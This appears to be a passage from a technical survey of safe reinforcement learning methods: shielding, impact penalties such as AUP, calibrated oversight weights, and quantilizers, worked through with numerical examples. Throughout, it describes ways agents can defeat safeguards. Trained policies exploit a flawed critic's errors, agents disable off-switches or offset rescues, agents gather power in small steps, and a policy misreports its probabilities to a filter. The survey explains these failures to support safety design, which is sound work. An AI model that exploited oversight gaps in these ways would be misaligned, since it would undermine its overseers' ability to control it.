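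Suppose the sensor in the small tank reports only "low" (level 1 or 2) or "high" (level 3 or 4). A shield still exists, because opening the valve is safe at both low levels and closing it is safe at both high ones. Suppose instead that the sensor reports only whether the level is odd or even. Level 1 requires an open valve and level 3 a closed one, so a shield would have to prevent any situation in which the level could be either 1 or 3. It cannot do this for long, even if the agent starts at a known level, so no shield exists.

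The list depends on which transitions and observations are possible, and their probabilities make no difference to it. For a rule that only forbids bad states, as Carr, Jansen and colleagues showed in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2023), the model may even include transitions that never occur, as long as it omits none that do. Across six grid worlds, they counted how often an agent entered a forbidden state:

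| Training | Violations in 5,000 training episodes | Violations afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No shield | 3,153 | 1,023 |
| Shield throughout | 0 | 0 |
| Shield removed suddenly after 1,000 episodes | 1,867 | 502 |
| Shield phased out from 1,000 episodes | 27 | 5 |

These results also test the argument of Alshiekh and colleagues that a shield must stay on after training. Agents went back to making dangerous choices when the shield was removed all at once. With gradual removal, they learned to avoid nearly all of these choices, but only the permanent shield kept violations at zero.

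Working with belief supports can require a lot of computation, because a model with *n* states has up to 2ⁿ − 1 of them. For a maze with 401 states, this upper bound exceeds 10¹²⁰, and the standard algorithm timed out. In *Compositional Shield Synthesis for Safe Reinforcement Learning in Partial Observability*, Carr, Bakirtzis and Topcu (2025) divided the maze into overlapping regions, computed a shield for each, and allowed only actions that all the shields accepted. This took 1,605 seconds. Their proof requires the regions to cover every state.

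Belief supports work badly when a camera's neural network occasionally mistakes almost any state for any other. The list of possible states then includes nearly every state, and the shield blocks nearly every action. In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) track probabilities instead. They use labelled data to estimate how often the network gives each output in each state, and put an interval around each rate. The shield then computes a range for the probability that the system is in each state.

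In their worked example, the system is in state 1 with a probability between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise in state 2. The network now gives an output that has a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. The lowest updated probability of state 1 is

0.4 × 0.7 / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) ≈ 0.54,

and the highest is about 0.87. An action that is safe only in state 1 therefore passes if the designer requires a 50% chance that it is safe, but not if the designer requires 60%. The guarantee has two layers: the intervals are correct with some chosen probability, and if they are, each allowed action has at least the required chance of being one that a shield with perfect sensors would allow. The computation is feasible only for smaller models. A cheaper version based on sampling handles larger ones but has no such guarantee.

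### Missing rules and unguarded actions

None of these methods helps with incomplete rules. More samples make the estimate of a known danger more accurate, but they do not add a missing rule to a shield, such as one that classifies boiling water as unsafe.

Designers can assign actions that the shield does not control to the opponent in the safety game, so that the shield has to keep the system safe whatever the policy does with them. Suppose the policy can also add up to one unit of water per step through a second pipe. At level 4 the tank may now overflow even with the valve closed, so level 4 drops out of the winning region. Levels 1 and 3 drop out next, because every action there can lead to level 4 or out of the safe range. Level 2 then drops out too, so no shield exists. The designer would have to block the pipe before relying on any shield.

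It can only do so if the designer knows about the pipe. The same limit applies to an AI agent in a test environment that its developers believe is isolated. If they have misconfigured the isolation, actions that count as harmless in the test can affect real systems, and a proof about the test environment does not cover those effects.

### How dependence on the policy returns

A learned model is most accurate in the states visited by the policy that collected the data. In the aircraft task, Brorholt and colleagues observed that the agent found an imperfect route early and kept using it, so the intervals along that route became narrow. Barely tried alternatives kept wide intervals and looked more dangerous. The shield then kept the agent on the familiar route, although a safer one may have existed. A different policy would therefore have produced a different shield, even though no formula in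 the method refers to the policy.

In this case the shield was cautious because it lacked information. A safety critic, a network that estimates future harm directly, may not become cautious when it lacks information. Suppose a car can brake at 5 m/s² and the critic has learned from a policy that always drives at about 15 m/s, where stopping takes 22.5 metres. A critic that estimates 1.5 metres for every metre per second of speed will be almost exactly right on all its data. If a new policy drives at 30 m/s, the critic will predict a stopping distance of 45 metres, but the car will need 90.

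Training a policy behind a flawed critic can increase risk, because the policy may learn to exploit the critic's errors. Suppose a delivery robot can choose among 100 shortcuts, each with a 10% risk of a crash, and the limit is 1% per trip. The critic correctly rejects 95 of them but wrongly rates the other five as safe. A policy that proposes shortcuts at random gets one past the shield 5% of the time and takes the safe road otherwise, so its risk is 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.5%, which is within the limit. A policy trained for speed learns which five shortcuts the shield allows and takes one on every trip, so its risk is 10%. The ordinary reward for fast deliveries is enough to produce this behavior, without any intention to defeat the shield.

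A guarantee for all policies in a correct model does not have this weakness, because the model has no errors for the learner to exploit. The robust shield keeps this advantage with a learned model. Its 95% confidence applies to the samples, and if the true probabilities lie within the intervals, the guarantee holds for every policy at once, including any later trained against the shield. Testing policies one at a time gives weaker protection. If a developer measures the cost of 1,000 policies and picks the one with the lowest result, its true cost is probably higher than measured, because the selection favours lucky measurements.

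ProSh's bound depends on the critic's largest error, and data from one policy cannot show the size of the error in states that policy never visited.

Some methods guarantee that a perception network's set of possible answers contains the truth, say, 95% of the time. A new policy can break that guarantee by visiting difficult states more often. Scarbro and Mangal estimate the error rate separately for each state, because the rate within a state does not depend on the policy. This holds only if the model's states are detailed enough. If two policies steer an aircraft along the same stretch of runway at different angles, and the model treats both angles as one state, perception errors may be more common under one policy than the other.

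## Impact penalties and how far they carry over to arbitrary policies

A shield does not protect against dangers missing from its rules. Impact penalties are meant to cover such gaps by penalizing the agent according to how much its actions change the world, whatever the change is. An agent carrying a box across a room would then walk round a vase even if its designer never thought about vases.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, describe such a penalty as a term subtracted from the ordinary reward. At each step the agent receives

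*r*(*s*, *a*) − λ · *d*(new state; baseline state).

The designer must choose a baseline state, a measure *d* of how far the new state deviates from it, and a weight λ.

Weighting the penalty against the task reward allows an agent to do some damage when the task requires it. An agent that makes omelettes has to break eggs, which is as irreversible as breaking a vase. The reward for the omelette can outweigh the penalty for breaking the eggs, but the time saved by walking through the vase can't outweigh the penalty for breaking it. Krakovna and colleagues prefer a penalty to a constraint because a constraint against all irreversible changes would rule out the omelette at any reward.

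### Compared with what?

The simplest baseline is the starting state, which works as long as only the agent changes the environment. Krakovna and colleagues show how this baseline can fail in a small simulated restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Once the customer has eaten the sushi, the starting state can no longer be reached, so an agent with this baseline has a reason to take the dish off the belt.

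The inaction baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the agent is not penalized for it. But suppose the agent's task is to rescue a vase from a belt that will carry it over the edge. Without the agent, the vase would break, so the agent keeps being penalized after the rescue because the vase is intact. It may therefore collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting.

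The stepwise inaction baseline compares each action with doing nothing *at that step*. The agent receives a penalty for the rescue once, when it happens, and has no reason to undo it afterwards. Doing nothing always has a penalty of zero.

On its own, this baseline misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the baseline. Designers usually fix this by simulating two futures, one in which the agent takes the action and then stays idle, and one in which it stays idle from the start. The penalty compares the two futures, and simulating them requires a model of the environment.

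### Reachable states and attainable goals

A measure of deviation could simply ask whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. This gives the maximum penalty for any irreversible change, so after breaking one vase the agent might as well break a hundred. Relative reachability instead averages the loss over all states:

*d* = (1/|S|) Σ_s max( R(*baseline*; *s*) − R(*new*; *s*), 0 ).

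Here R(*x*; *y*) measures how easily an agent acting optimally can get from state *x* to state *y*. It is 1 if *x* and *y* are the same and 0 if *y* cannot be reached from *x*. States that have become easier to reach do not count toward the penalty.

Suppose a room contains ten vases, each either whole or broken, so that it has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible states. Breaking the first vase makes half of those states unreachable, for a penalty of 0.5. Breaking a second adds 0.25, and by the tenth the extra penalty is about 0.001. The measure distinguishes one broken vase from ten, but the last few add almost nothing to the penalty. Krakovna and colleagues suggest that designers could give some states more weight than others, perhaps by learning the weights from human feedback.

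Attainable utility preservation, or AUP, replaces states with goals. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the agent a set of auxiliary reward functions in addition to its task. For each one, Q_i(*s*, *a*) is the total reward that an optimal agent could collect after taking action *a* in state *s*. The penalty is the total change in these values compared with doing nothing, written ∅:

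penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σᵢ | Q_i(*s*, *a*) − Q_i(*s*, ∅) |.

With one auxiliary reward for each vase, every broken vase adds the same penalty. The full method divides the penalty by a scaling factor, such as the sum of the values Q_i(*s*, ∅), so that the units of the auxiliary rewards do not matter.

The argument for AUP is that damage tends to interfere with many goals at once. Spilled paint interferes with every goal that requires a clean floor, and the designer's real goal may be one of them even if nobody wrote it down. An agent that stays able to pursue a variety of goals is therefore likely to stay able to pursue the right one after a correction.

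AUP penalizes gains in auxiliary values as well as losses, to deter the agent from disabling its off-switch. When an agent is about to be shut down, disabling the switch only raises all its auxiliary values compared with doing nothing, so a penalty on losses alone would not discourage it.

### A crate in the way

Suppose a robot can wait, push a crate aside, or go around it. Pushing the crate wedges it permanently in a corner. The designer has chosen two auxiliary rewards, one of which depends on the robot being able to move the crate. We can leave out the scaling factor in this small example.

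| Action | Auxiliary values | Penalty | Task value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 5, 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Push the crate | 1, 4 | 4 | 10 | 10 − 4λ |
| Go round it | 5, 3.5 | 0.5 | 9 | 9 − 0.5λ |

Without a penalty, the robot pushes the crate. It goes around the crate instead when 3.5λ is greater than 1, so the penalty weight λ has to be above 1/3.5, or about 0.29. When λ is above 18, the robot does nothing.

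The range of useful weights is wide here, but it could be narrower. If going round lowered the second auxiliary value to 0.5, its penalty would be 3.5, and the robot would go round only for weights between 2 and about 2.57. A designer might start with a high weight and lower it by 1.5 at a time until the robot does something useful. Lowering it from 3 to 1.5 would take the robot straight from waiting to wedging the crate. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) warn in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* that this kind of tuning can skip the safe range.

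### Early tests in gridworlds

Turner and colleagues tested AUP in five small gridworlds, each with a different side effect the agent could cause: wedging a crate in a corner, bumping into a person, disabling an off-switch, putting a rescued vase back on a belt, or stopping a pallet on its way to someone. The designers did not specify any of these side effects to the agent. Its auxiliary rewards were 30 randomly generated functions.

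| Method | Baseline | Changes that count | Side effects it failed to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | none | none | crate, person, off-switch |
| Relative reachability | inaction | losses | off-switch, vase |
| AUP | stepwise inaction | all | none |
| AUP, variant | starting state | all | off-switch, pallet |
| AUP, variant | inaction | all | vase |
| AUP, variant | stepwise inaction | losses | off-switch |
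| AUP without a model | stepwise inaction | all, one step ahead | off-switch |

The variants show that most of the difference between methods comes from the choice of baseline and whether gains are counted. Turner and colleagues expect that relative reachability would also pass all five tests with the same choices. In the crate world, five random auxiliary rewards were enough to prevent the side effect, which supports the idea that damage affects many goals at once.

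These worlds were tiny. The penalty could also prevent the agent from finishing its task. Reaching the goal ended the episode, so the agent could no longer earn any auxiliary reward. The scaled penalty for this was 1, the same as the reward for reaching the goal, so with any penalty weight above 1 the agent never finished.

Krakovna and colleagues ran similar tests and found that relative reachability and attainable utility both did well with the stepwise baseline. But for each test they picked the penalty weight that scored best on a hidden measure of the designer's true preferences. A designer who had such a measure could have trained the agent on it. The experiments therefore show that a good weight exists, but they don't show that a designer could find it in practice.

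### SafeLife

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder benchmark based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. The agent earns reward by building or removing certain patterns. Each level also contains fragile green patterns, which the agent gets no reward for leaving alone. Agents trained without a penalty learned their tasks but tended to cause large side effects.

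AUP has to estimate auxiliary values for billions of states here, so Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used only one auxiliary reward in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*. They let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress its observations into a single number, and used that number as the reward. Nobody designed this reward to relate to green cells. They then compared AUP with PPO, the same learning algorithm without the penalty.

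| Task | AUP's side effects as a share of PPO's | AUP's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 27.8% | higher than PPO's |
| Remove patterns | about 75% | about the same |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% of PPO's |

In a separate set of runs on the first task, AUP caused just over half of PPO's side effects while earning 98% of its reward, so the 27.8% figure may have been lucky. A cruder penalty, applied for every cell that differed from its starting state, prevented more damage than AUP in two of the tasks where the levels were otherwise static, but the agent earned less reward. When new cells appeared at random, the agent with the cruder penalty usually earned no reward.

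Turner and colleagues tested the agents on the levels they had trained on, and side effects tended to increase with the number of training levels. Raising the final penalty weight from 0.1 to 0.5 made the agent more cautious, and at higher settings it stopped moving. AUP also does not protect against serious mistakes during training. These results are good evidence that a measure with no information about what matters can reduce damage, but the method does not guarantee that it will.

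### Where an objective enters

The task reward appears in the formula only because the designer subtracts the penalty from it. It determines how much impact is worth accepting. The penalties themselves do not depend on the task reward. In the crate example, they would still be 0, 4 and 0.5 if the robot were delivering parcels, looking for the exit or moving at random.

AUP's auxiliary values use objectives separate from the agent's own and describe how well an optimal agent could achieve them from a given state. A robot that moves at random would probably never have made good use of the crate, but it still receives a penalty of 4 for pushing it into the corner, because a competent controller that took over later would have lost that option. The penalty depends on the environment, the available actions and the designer's list of auxiliary rewards. Relative reachability likewise depends on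 what the best possible policy could reach, not on the current policy's goal.

Impact penalties work through training, so their effect depends on what the agent learns to pursue. The method assumes that an agent trained on a penalised reward will avoid impact, but a policy can learn the wrong thing from a penalty, as it can from a reward or a cost. If the trained policy pushes a crate into the corner, the penalty correctly measures the damage but does not prevent it.

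### A limit in place of a reward

A designer can use the same penalties without any task reward by blocking every action whose penalty is above a fixed limit. With a limit of 1, the robot may wait or go round the crate but may not push it. This filter works on any policy that proposes actions. If the policy proposes to push, the filter substitutes waiting, which is always allowed because its penalty is zero under the stepwise baseline.

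The filter needs only the current state and the proposed action. If the auxiliary values are correct, it guarantees for every policy that no executed action has a penalty above the limit. If a network estimates those values, a policy trained with the filter in place may learn to exploit the network's errors, as the delivery robot did with its flawed critic.

Without the task reward, the filter cannot distinguish side effects that the task requires from those that are avoidable. Suppose the crate blocks a corridor completely. An agent with a penalty weight of 1 would push it, because the task reward of 10 minus the penalty of 4 is better than 0. The filter would make the robot wait forever. Raising the limit to 4 would let the robot through, but would also let it push the crate when there is room to go round. A penalised agent compares each action with the alternatives and with the value of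 the task, but the limit judges each action by itself.

Many small impacts can also add up. Going round the crate lowers the second auxiliary value by 0.5. If each further detour does the same, eight detours lower it from 4 to 0, even though each one stays within a limit of 1. The stepwise baseline allows this because it resets at each step.

A limit on the running total would catch the accumulation. With a limit of 2, the filter would stop the robot after four detours. But AUP counts all changes, so an action that repaired some of the damage would also count toward the limit. The designer could count only losses, but the filter would then no longer stop an agent from disabling its off-switch.

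Measuring impact as the distance from the world in which the agent had never acted avoids double counting, because a repair reduces that distance. However, waiting might fail the filter's test, because the effects of earlier actions can keep growing while the agent stands still. The filter would therefore have to look ahead and block any action that could lead to a state with no permitted option. This would make it a shield whose safety rule is a limit on total impact.

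### A weight that adjusts itself

Calibrated Collective Oversight (CCO), which Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, introduced in May 2026, moves AUP's penalty from training to deployment. It replaces the auxiliary values with arbitrary scorers, called overseers. A scorer might be a small language model, a simple heuristic or anything else that gives each action a number. The penalty Δ(*s*, *a*) adds up how much each overseer's score for the action differs from its score for a baseline action, such as asking a human. CCO then selects the action with the highest value of

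U(*s*, *a*) − λ Δ(*s*, *a*),

where U(*s*, *a*) is the agent's own score for the action. The policy doesn't have to learn to avoid impact, because the selection happens outside it.

The operator chooses a target α for the average loss, a number between 0 and 1 that records how bad each outcome was. After each step CCO updates the weight:

new λ = λ + η × (loss − α),

where η is a step size. The weight rises after a harmful action and falls slowly after harmless ones.

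This leads to a bound on the average loss. Let λ̄ be a weight high enough to make the baseline action win in every state. At or above λ̄ there are no more losses, so the weight falls, and it can therefore never exceed λ̄ + η. Every loss above the target pushes the weight up, so the total excess has a limit too. If the weight starts at λ₀, then after *n* steps

average loss ≤ α + [ (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 ] / *n*.

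The bound holds for any sequence of states, even one that an adversary has chosen. It assumes that:

- the numbers of states and actions are finite;
- the baseline action never causes a loss;
- every other action has a penalty above zero, so the overseers must score it differently from the baseline;
- the starting weight is at most λ̄ + η;
- CCO observes each loss exactly and immediately.

Overman and Bayati show that the last assumption can be relaxed. A delay of at most D steps adds D/*n* to the bound. Random errors that average to zero add a term that shrinks as 1/√*n*. Errors always in the same direction can leave a permanent gap, so a judge that consistently overlooks one kind of harm will let the true loss exceed the target.

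Suppose the robot faces the same crate repeatedly, each push counts as a loss of 1, and the target is 10%. With a starting weight of 0 and a step size of 0.1, the robot pushes the crate four times in a row, which raises the weight to 0.36, and then starts going round the crate. Each detour lowers the weight by 0.01. After eight detours the weight is below 0.29, so the robot pushes again. From then on it pushes the crate once in every ten steps. CCO keeps lowering the weight until a loss occurs, so a policy that prefers harmful actions ends up causing harm at the target rate.

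The bound can also be loose. In this example λ̄ is 18, the weight at which the robot would stop going round the crate. After 1,000 steps the bound is 28.1%, but the robot has pushed the crate in 10.3% of them. After 100 steps the bound is above 100%, so it rules nothing out.

### Results in a text game

Overman and Bayati tested CCO on MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text adventure games in which people have labelled unethical choices, such as stealing or betraying someone. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, scored the available options according to its own preferences. Five copies of a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5, served as overseers, each with a different concern, such as honesty or fairness. In the game *Hero of Kendrickstone*, ten runs of 100 steps each gave these averages:

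| Method | Violations | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always the baseline action | 0.0% | 35.0 |
| CCO, target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 |
| CCO, target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 |
| CCO, target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 |
| No oversight | 21.5% | 54.0 |

At a target of 10%, CCO roughly halved the violations. The reward fell from 54.0 to 49.0, a drop smaller than the reported spread of 7 to 8 points in each figure. Overman and Bayati attribute the overshoot at the 5% target to the short runs.

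The experiment is better evidence for the automatic weight than for the overseers. The game has no option to do nothing, so the baseline was whichever option had the fewest violations according to further calls to Sonnet. This made the assumption of a harmless baseline true almost by definition. But an operator who could count every option's violations before acting would not need overseers, because a simple rule could block the bad options.

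### Doing without the agent's scores

CCO still needs the agent's score for each option, which many policies do not provide. This is a weaker requirement than knowing the objective, because CCO has no access to the reasons for the scores. However, CCO cannot be used with a closed system that outputs only its chosen action.

For such a policy, an engineer can make up the scores, giving 1 to the policy's proposed action and 0 to the baseline action. The selection rule then allows the proposal if its penalty is below 1/λ and otherwise takes the baseline. This is the impact filter with a limit that tightens after harm and relaxes after harmless steps. The proof still holds if every action other than the baseline has a penalty above some fixed positive number, because a large enough λ then blocks every proposal. The loss bound therefore extends to every policy that proposes actions.

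Without real scores, the filter can't find the policy's second choice. When it blocks a push, the robot waits, although the policy might have scored going round nearly as high. As with constrained Markov decision processes, the objective helps performance but is not needed for the safety bound. One advantage of made-up scores is that the policy can't inflate them. A policy that reports its own scores could exaggerate the value of a harmful action, and CCO would then need a higher weight, and probably more losses, before it blocked that action.

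### When doing nothing is the wrong comparison

All of these methods need a harmless default. Stopping will usually do for a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a motorway will probably crash if the controller does nothing. The penalty also stops working when doing nothing causes harm. In an example from Krakovna and colleagues, a car is on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash at almost any moment. The penalty measures change relative to that crash, so the agent isn't penalised for spilling coffee on the seats.

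One could use a better default, such as following the road. This default is the same as the trusted backup in the Simplex architecture, and someone has to design it for each kind of machine. An impact filter on a car therefore needs as much engineering as Simplex, in addition to its auxiliary rewards.

The stepwise baseline also removes useful incentives for the agent to clean up after itself. Lindner and colleagues discuss an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent is penalized for the vase when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards, so it has no incentive to close it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) proposes rewarding the agent for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks, without giving it an incentive to interfere with events it did not cause. To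 keep the agent from undoing its own work, this approach also has to reward it for as long as the task stays done. Lindner and colleagues object that the agent would then have a reason to resist being switched off, and that some tasks are never finished. The problem was still unsolved when they wrote, and *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) again used the stepwise baseline.

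An impact filter gives the policy incentives of this kind only if it is present during training, but it can make the shopping problem worse. Closing the door saves the vase. That outcome is a large change compared with standing still, so a filter that counts all changes may stop the agent from closing the door. It may block the rescue of the vase on the conveyor belt for the same reason.

Penalties can also be unrealistic for actions with delayed effects, because the simulated futures assume that the agent stays idle after acting. A simulated robot that jumps, for example, never prepares to land. Lindner and colleagues suggest simulating the agent's actual policy instead. This would make the penalties more realistic, but the penalty for an action would depend on what the policy does next. The filter would need a copy of the policy, and engineers would have to recompute the penalties whenever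 they replaced the policy.

### Which changes matter, and to whom

In Lindner and colleagues' example of a chemical plant, the penalty depends on the mass of waste, so the agent may choose a reaction that produces a little poison over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Changing the penalty's coefficient does not help, since the measure still depends only on mass. AUP can distinguish between the two gases if the designer includes auxiliary rewards that depend on clean air, but the designer must then know in advance that air quality matters, and impact penalties were supposed to make such foresight unnecessary.

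AUP's auxiliary values also describe only what the *agent* could do. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) contrasts this with a shield-like method that protects the people whom the agent's actions affect. If a robot has no use for a staircase, blocking it may barely change what the robot can do, however inconvenient it is for everyone else. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021) addresses this by adding to the agent's reward an estimate of how well others will be able to pursue their goals afterwards. One version averages this estimate over a set of possible goals, and another uses the worst case, which is meant to avoid rare disasters. A filter could use the same estimates without knowing the agent's objective, but someone would have to supply plausible goals for the other people.

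Penalising harm to others can also reduce useful behaviour. In *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026), language-model agents did each other favours that sometimes damaged the work of an absent team. A penalty for such harm lowered the share of harmful outcomes from 43.9% to 24.1% among favours designed as traps. It also lowered the share of requests the agents granted, from 77.5% to 70.5%.

### Harm that happens only once

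Limiting the average loss is a poor safeguard against a disaster that can happen only once. CCO raises its weight after a loss, so a catastrophe can affect the weight only once it has happened. Each harmless step lowers the weight, so a long period without losses weakens the protection further. Unless the operator stops the weight at zero, it can become negative, and CCO would then favour actions that the overseers find unusual. Overman and Bayati accept that their method does not suit extremely rare catastrophes and recommend combining it with a monitor that checks individual actions.

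A fixed impact limit can block a drastic action the first time a policy proposes it. It is less useful against an agent that gathers influence in small steps that each stay within the limit. Turner (2022) writes in his dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, that he has no method that reliably prevents agents from seeking power, despite AUP's success with the off-switch.

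## Quantilization with and without a utility function

A quantilizer limits how far an agent can depart from a base distribution, which is a distribution over actions that its designers already trust. The base distribution might give each action the probability that a person would choose it. The quantilizer ranks the actions by expected utility and draws at random from the best fraction *q* of the base distribution. Unlike an impact penalty, it doesn't need a way to measure change or a harmless default. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in a 2016 paper as an alternative to agents that always take the action with the highest expected utility.

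MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of Taylor's work, mentions an agent that has to win money on the stock market and has no regard for whether it causes a crash. With some invented numbers, its choice might look like this:

| Plan | Base probability | Expected profit | Probability with *q* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold bonds | 0.70 | 2 | 0 |
| Buy a share fund | 0.25 | 5 | 0.50 |
| Pick a few shares | 0.049 | 8 | 0.49 |
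| Cause a crash and bet on it | 0.001 | 100 | 0.01 |

An agent that maximises profit always causes the crash. The quantilizer works down the ranking until it has collected a tenth of the base probability: 0.001 from the crash, 0.049 from picking shares and 0.05 from the share fund. It multiplies these numbers by 10 so that they add up to 1. The crash is then ten times as likely as under the base distribution, but its probability is still only 1%.

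### The 1/*q* bound

Write D(*a*) for the base probability of action *a* and Q(*a*) for its probability under the quantilizer. An action outside the best fraction gets probability zero. An action inside it gets D(*a*)/*q*, and the one on the boundary gets less than that. So for every action

Q(*a*) ≤ D(*a*)/*q*.

Now let *c*(*a*) be the harm that action *a* does, where harm is never negative. Multiplying both sides by *c*(*a*) and adding up over all actions gives

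expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of the base distribution.

With *q* = 0.01 and a base risk of one in a million, the risk is at most one in ten thousand. The designer does not have to know which actions are harmful, such as those that cause a crash in the trading example, because the inequality holds for every possible *c*.

Taylor also proved that no other rule with this guarantee achieves a higher expected utility. The guarantee covers every possible harm, including harm caused entirely by one action, so the rule can't make any action more than 1/*q* times as likely as the base does. A quantilizer gets the most utility possible under this cap by giving the top-ranked action as much probability as the cap allows, then the next one, until the probability runs out.

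The bound on a quantilizer's expected harm depends on harm never being negative. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits an agent's true performance into an explicit reward, which the designer wrote down, and an implicit reward, which the designer left out. Suppose that half of a clinic's usual procedures have an unwritten benefit of 10 and the other half an unwritten harm of 10, so the average implicit reward is zero. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.5 that happens to rank the harmful half higher loses 10 every time, which is more than any multiple of that average. Carey proves that if implicit rewards can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only pure imitation of the base has any guarantee. If the losses are limited but the benefits are not, either imitation or plain optimisation has a better guarantee than a quantilizer. The probability of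 a disaster is never negative, so the bound on it still holds.

### Five steps or one plan

The bound covers a single choice, and an agent that quantilizes at every step can far exceed it. Suppose a five-step task ends in disaster only if the agent makes a particular choice at every step, and the base distribution gives that choice a probability of 0.1 each time. The base risk is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If the utility function ranks the dangerous choice first at every step, an agent with *q* = 0.1 always makes it, and disaster is certain. The bound lets each step raise the probability of the dangerous choice by a factor of 10, so five steps can raise the risk by a factor of 100,000.

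The remedy is to quantilize once, over complete plans, where a plan is a policy for the whole task, including what to do if things turn out differently than expected. The agent draws one plan from the best tenth of the base distribution over plans and follows it throughout, so the risk is at most ten times the base risk, or one in 10,000.

This safety limits performance. Suppose a task consists of 100 independent decisions, and the base gets each one right half the time. Quantilizing each decision with *q* = 0.5 gets all 100 right, but the permitted factor for the whole task is 2¹⁰⁰. Quantilizing over whole plans with *q* = 0.1 keeps the factor at 10 but gets only about 59 right, because even the best tenth of human-like plans contains many ordinary mistakes.

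Quantilizing each step separately is acceptable if harms add up across steps and no choice affects the situation in later steps, because each step's expected harm is then at most 1/*q* times that of the base distribution. A commenter on the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* warns that correlations between episodes, such as successive days of trading, can make harms compound instead of adding up.

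A designer with a model of the environment can also take an intermediate approach, adding a constraint to the linear programme for constrained Markov decision processes. The constraint limits the share of time the agent spends taking any action in any state to *k* times the base policy's share. It is linear, so the problem remains easy to solve, and it keeps every non-negative cost that adds up over steps within *k* times its value under the base policy. If a disaster depends on a sequence of choices, the state has to record that sequence for the bound to apply.

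### What the utility function is for

The proof of the bound does not use the utility function, which only ranks the options. Ranking actions takes much less information than assigning each one a number. *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, a forum post on building quantilizers from models of human text, defines a quantilizer by a base distribution, a fraction *q* and any ordering of the outputs. The ordering can come from a person who compares two plans at a time, a panel that grades each plan, or a classifier that only accepts or rejects. If a classifier accepts a fifth of the base distribution's outputs, sampling from the base until the classifier accepts one makes no output more than five times as likely as it was under the base.

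The agent also does not need a list of all actions with their probabilities. It can draw 1,000 samples from the base distribution, rank them and pick one of the best 100 at random. An action with base probability D(*a*) appears on average 1,000 × D(*a*) times among the samples. Each appearance has at most a 1 in 100 chance of being chosen, so the agent picks the action with probability at most 10 × D(*a*), the same bound as for an exact quantilizer with *q* = 0.1.

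Best-of-*n* sampling is a simpler method that draws *n* samples from the base distribution and takes the highest-ranked one. It makes any action at most *n* times as likely as under the base distribution, because an action can only be chosen if it is among the samples. With *n* = 10, the chosen action outranks about 91% of the base distribution on average, while a quantilizer's choice from the top tenth outranks 95%. Both methods make an action at most ten times as likely, so the quantilizer does slightly better under the same limit on risk, as Taylor's optimality result implies.

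These limits hold whatever the quality of the ranking, so a mistaken or even malicious ranker can make the result useless but cannot raise the expected harm above the bound.

### Capping an arbitrary policy

The base distribution can also restrain a policy that has no ranking of actions. Let π(*a*) be the policy's probability for action *a*, and let *k* be a cap of at least 1.

1. Reduce every probability above *k* × D(*a*) to *k* × D(*a*).
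2. Add up what is left. If the total is below 1, call the missing amount *m*.
3. Fill the gap from the base, by adding *m* × D(*a*) to each action.

After the first step, each action has at most *k* times its base probability, D(*a*). The refill adds at most another D(*a*), because *m* is at most 1. Each action's final probability is therefore at most (*k* + 1) × D(*a*), so expected harm is at most *k* + 1 times the base's. The table applies a cap of 10 to a policy that would otherwise cause the crash 70% of the time.

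| Plan | Base | Policy | After the cap | After the refill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold bonds | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.583 |
| Buy a share fund | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2725 |
| Pick a few shares | 0.049 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1338 |
| Cause a crash | 0.001 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.0107 |

The probability of a crash falls from 0.7 to about 0.0107. A policy that already respects the cap is left unchanged, whatever its aims. This version needs no objective, so it belongs with shields, although it limits the probability of an action instead of forbidding it. Like a quantilizer, it has to apply to complete plans or outputs, because capping each of *n* steps separately allows a combined factor of up to (*k* + 1)ⁿ.

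The operator can get the same probabilities as the table without going through all the actions. The policy draws one action *a*, and the operator carries it out with probability *k* × D(*a*)/π(*a*), or with certainty if this is more than 1. If the operator rejects the action, it draws a replacement from the base. This requires only D(*a*) and π(*a*) for the proposed action.

The reported probabilities must be accurate. If the reported probability of choosing the crash is 1% when the true probability is 70%, the operator will allow every crash the policy proposes. An operator who cannot trust the report can treat each proposal as if the policy had chosen it with probability 1, like a shield that receives only the action, but will then replace harmless proposals more often.

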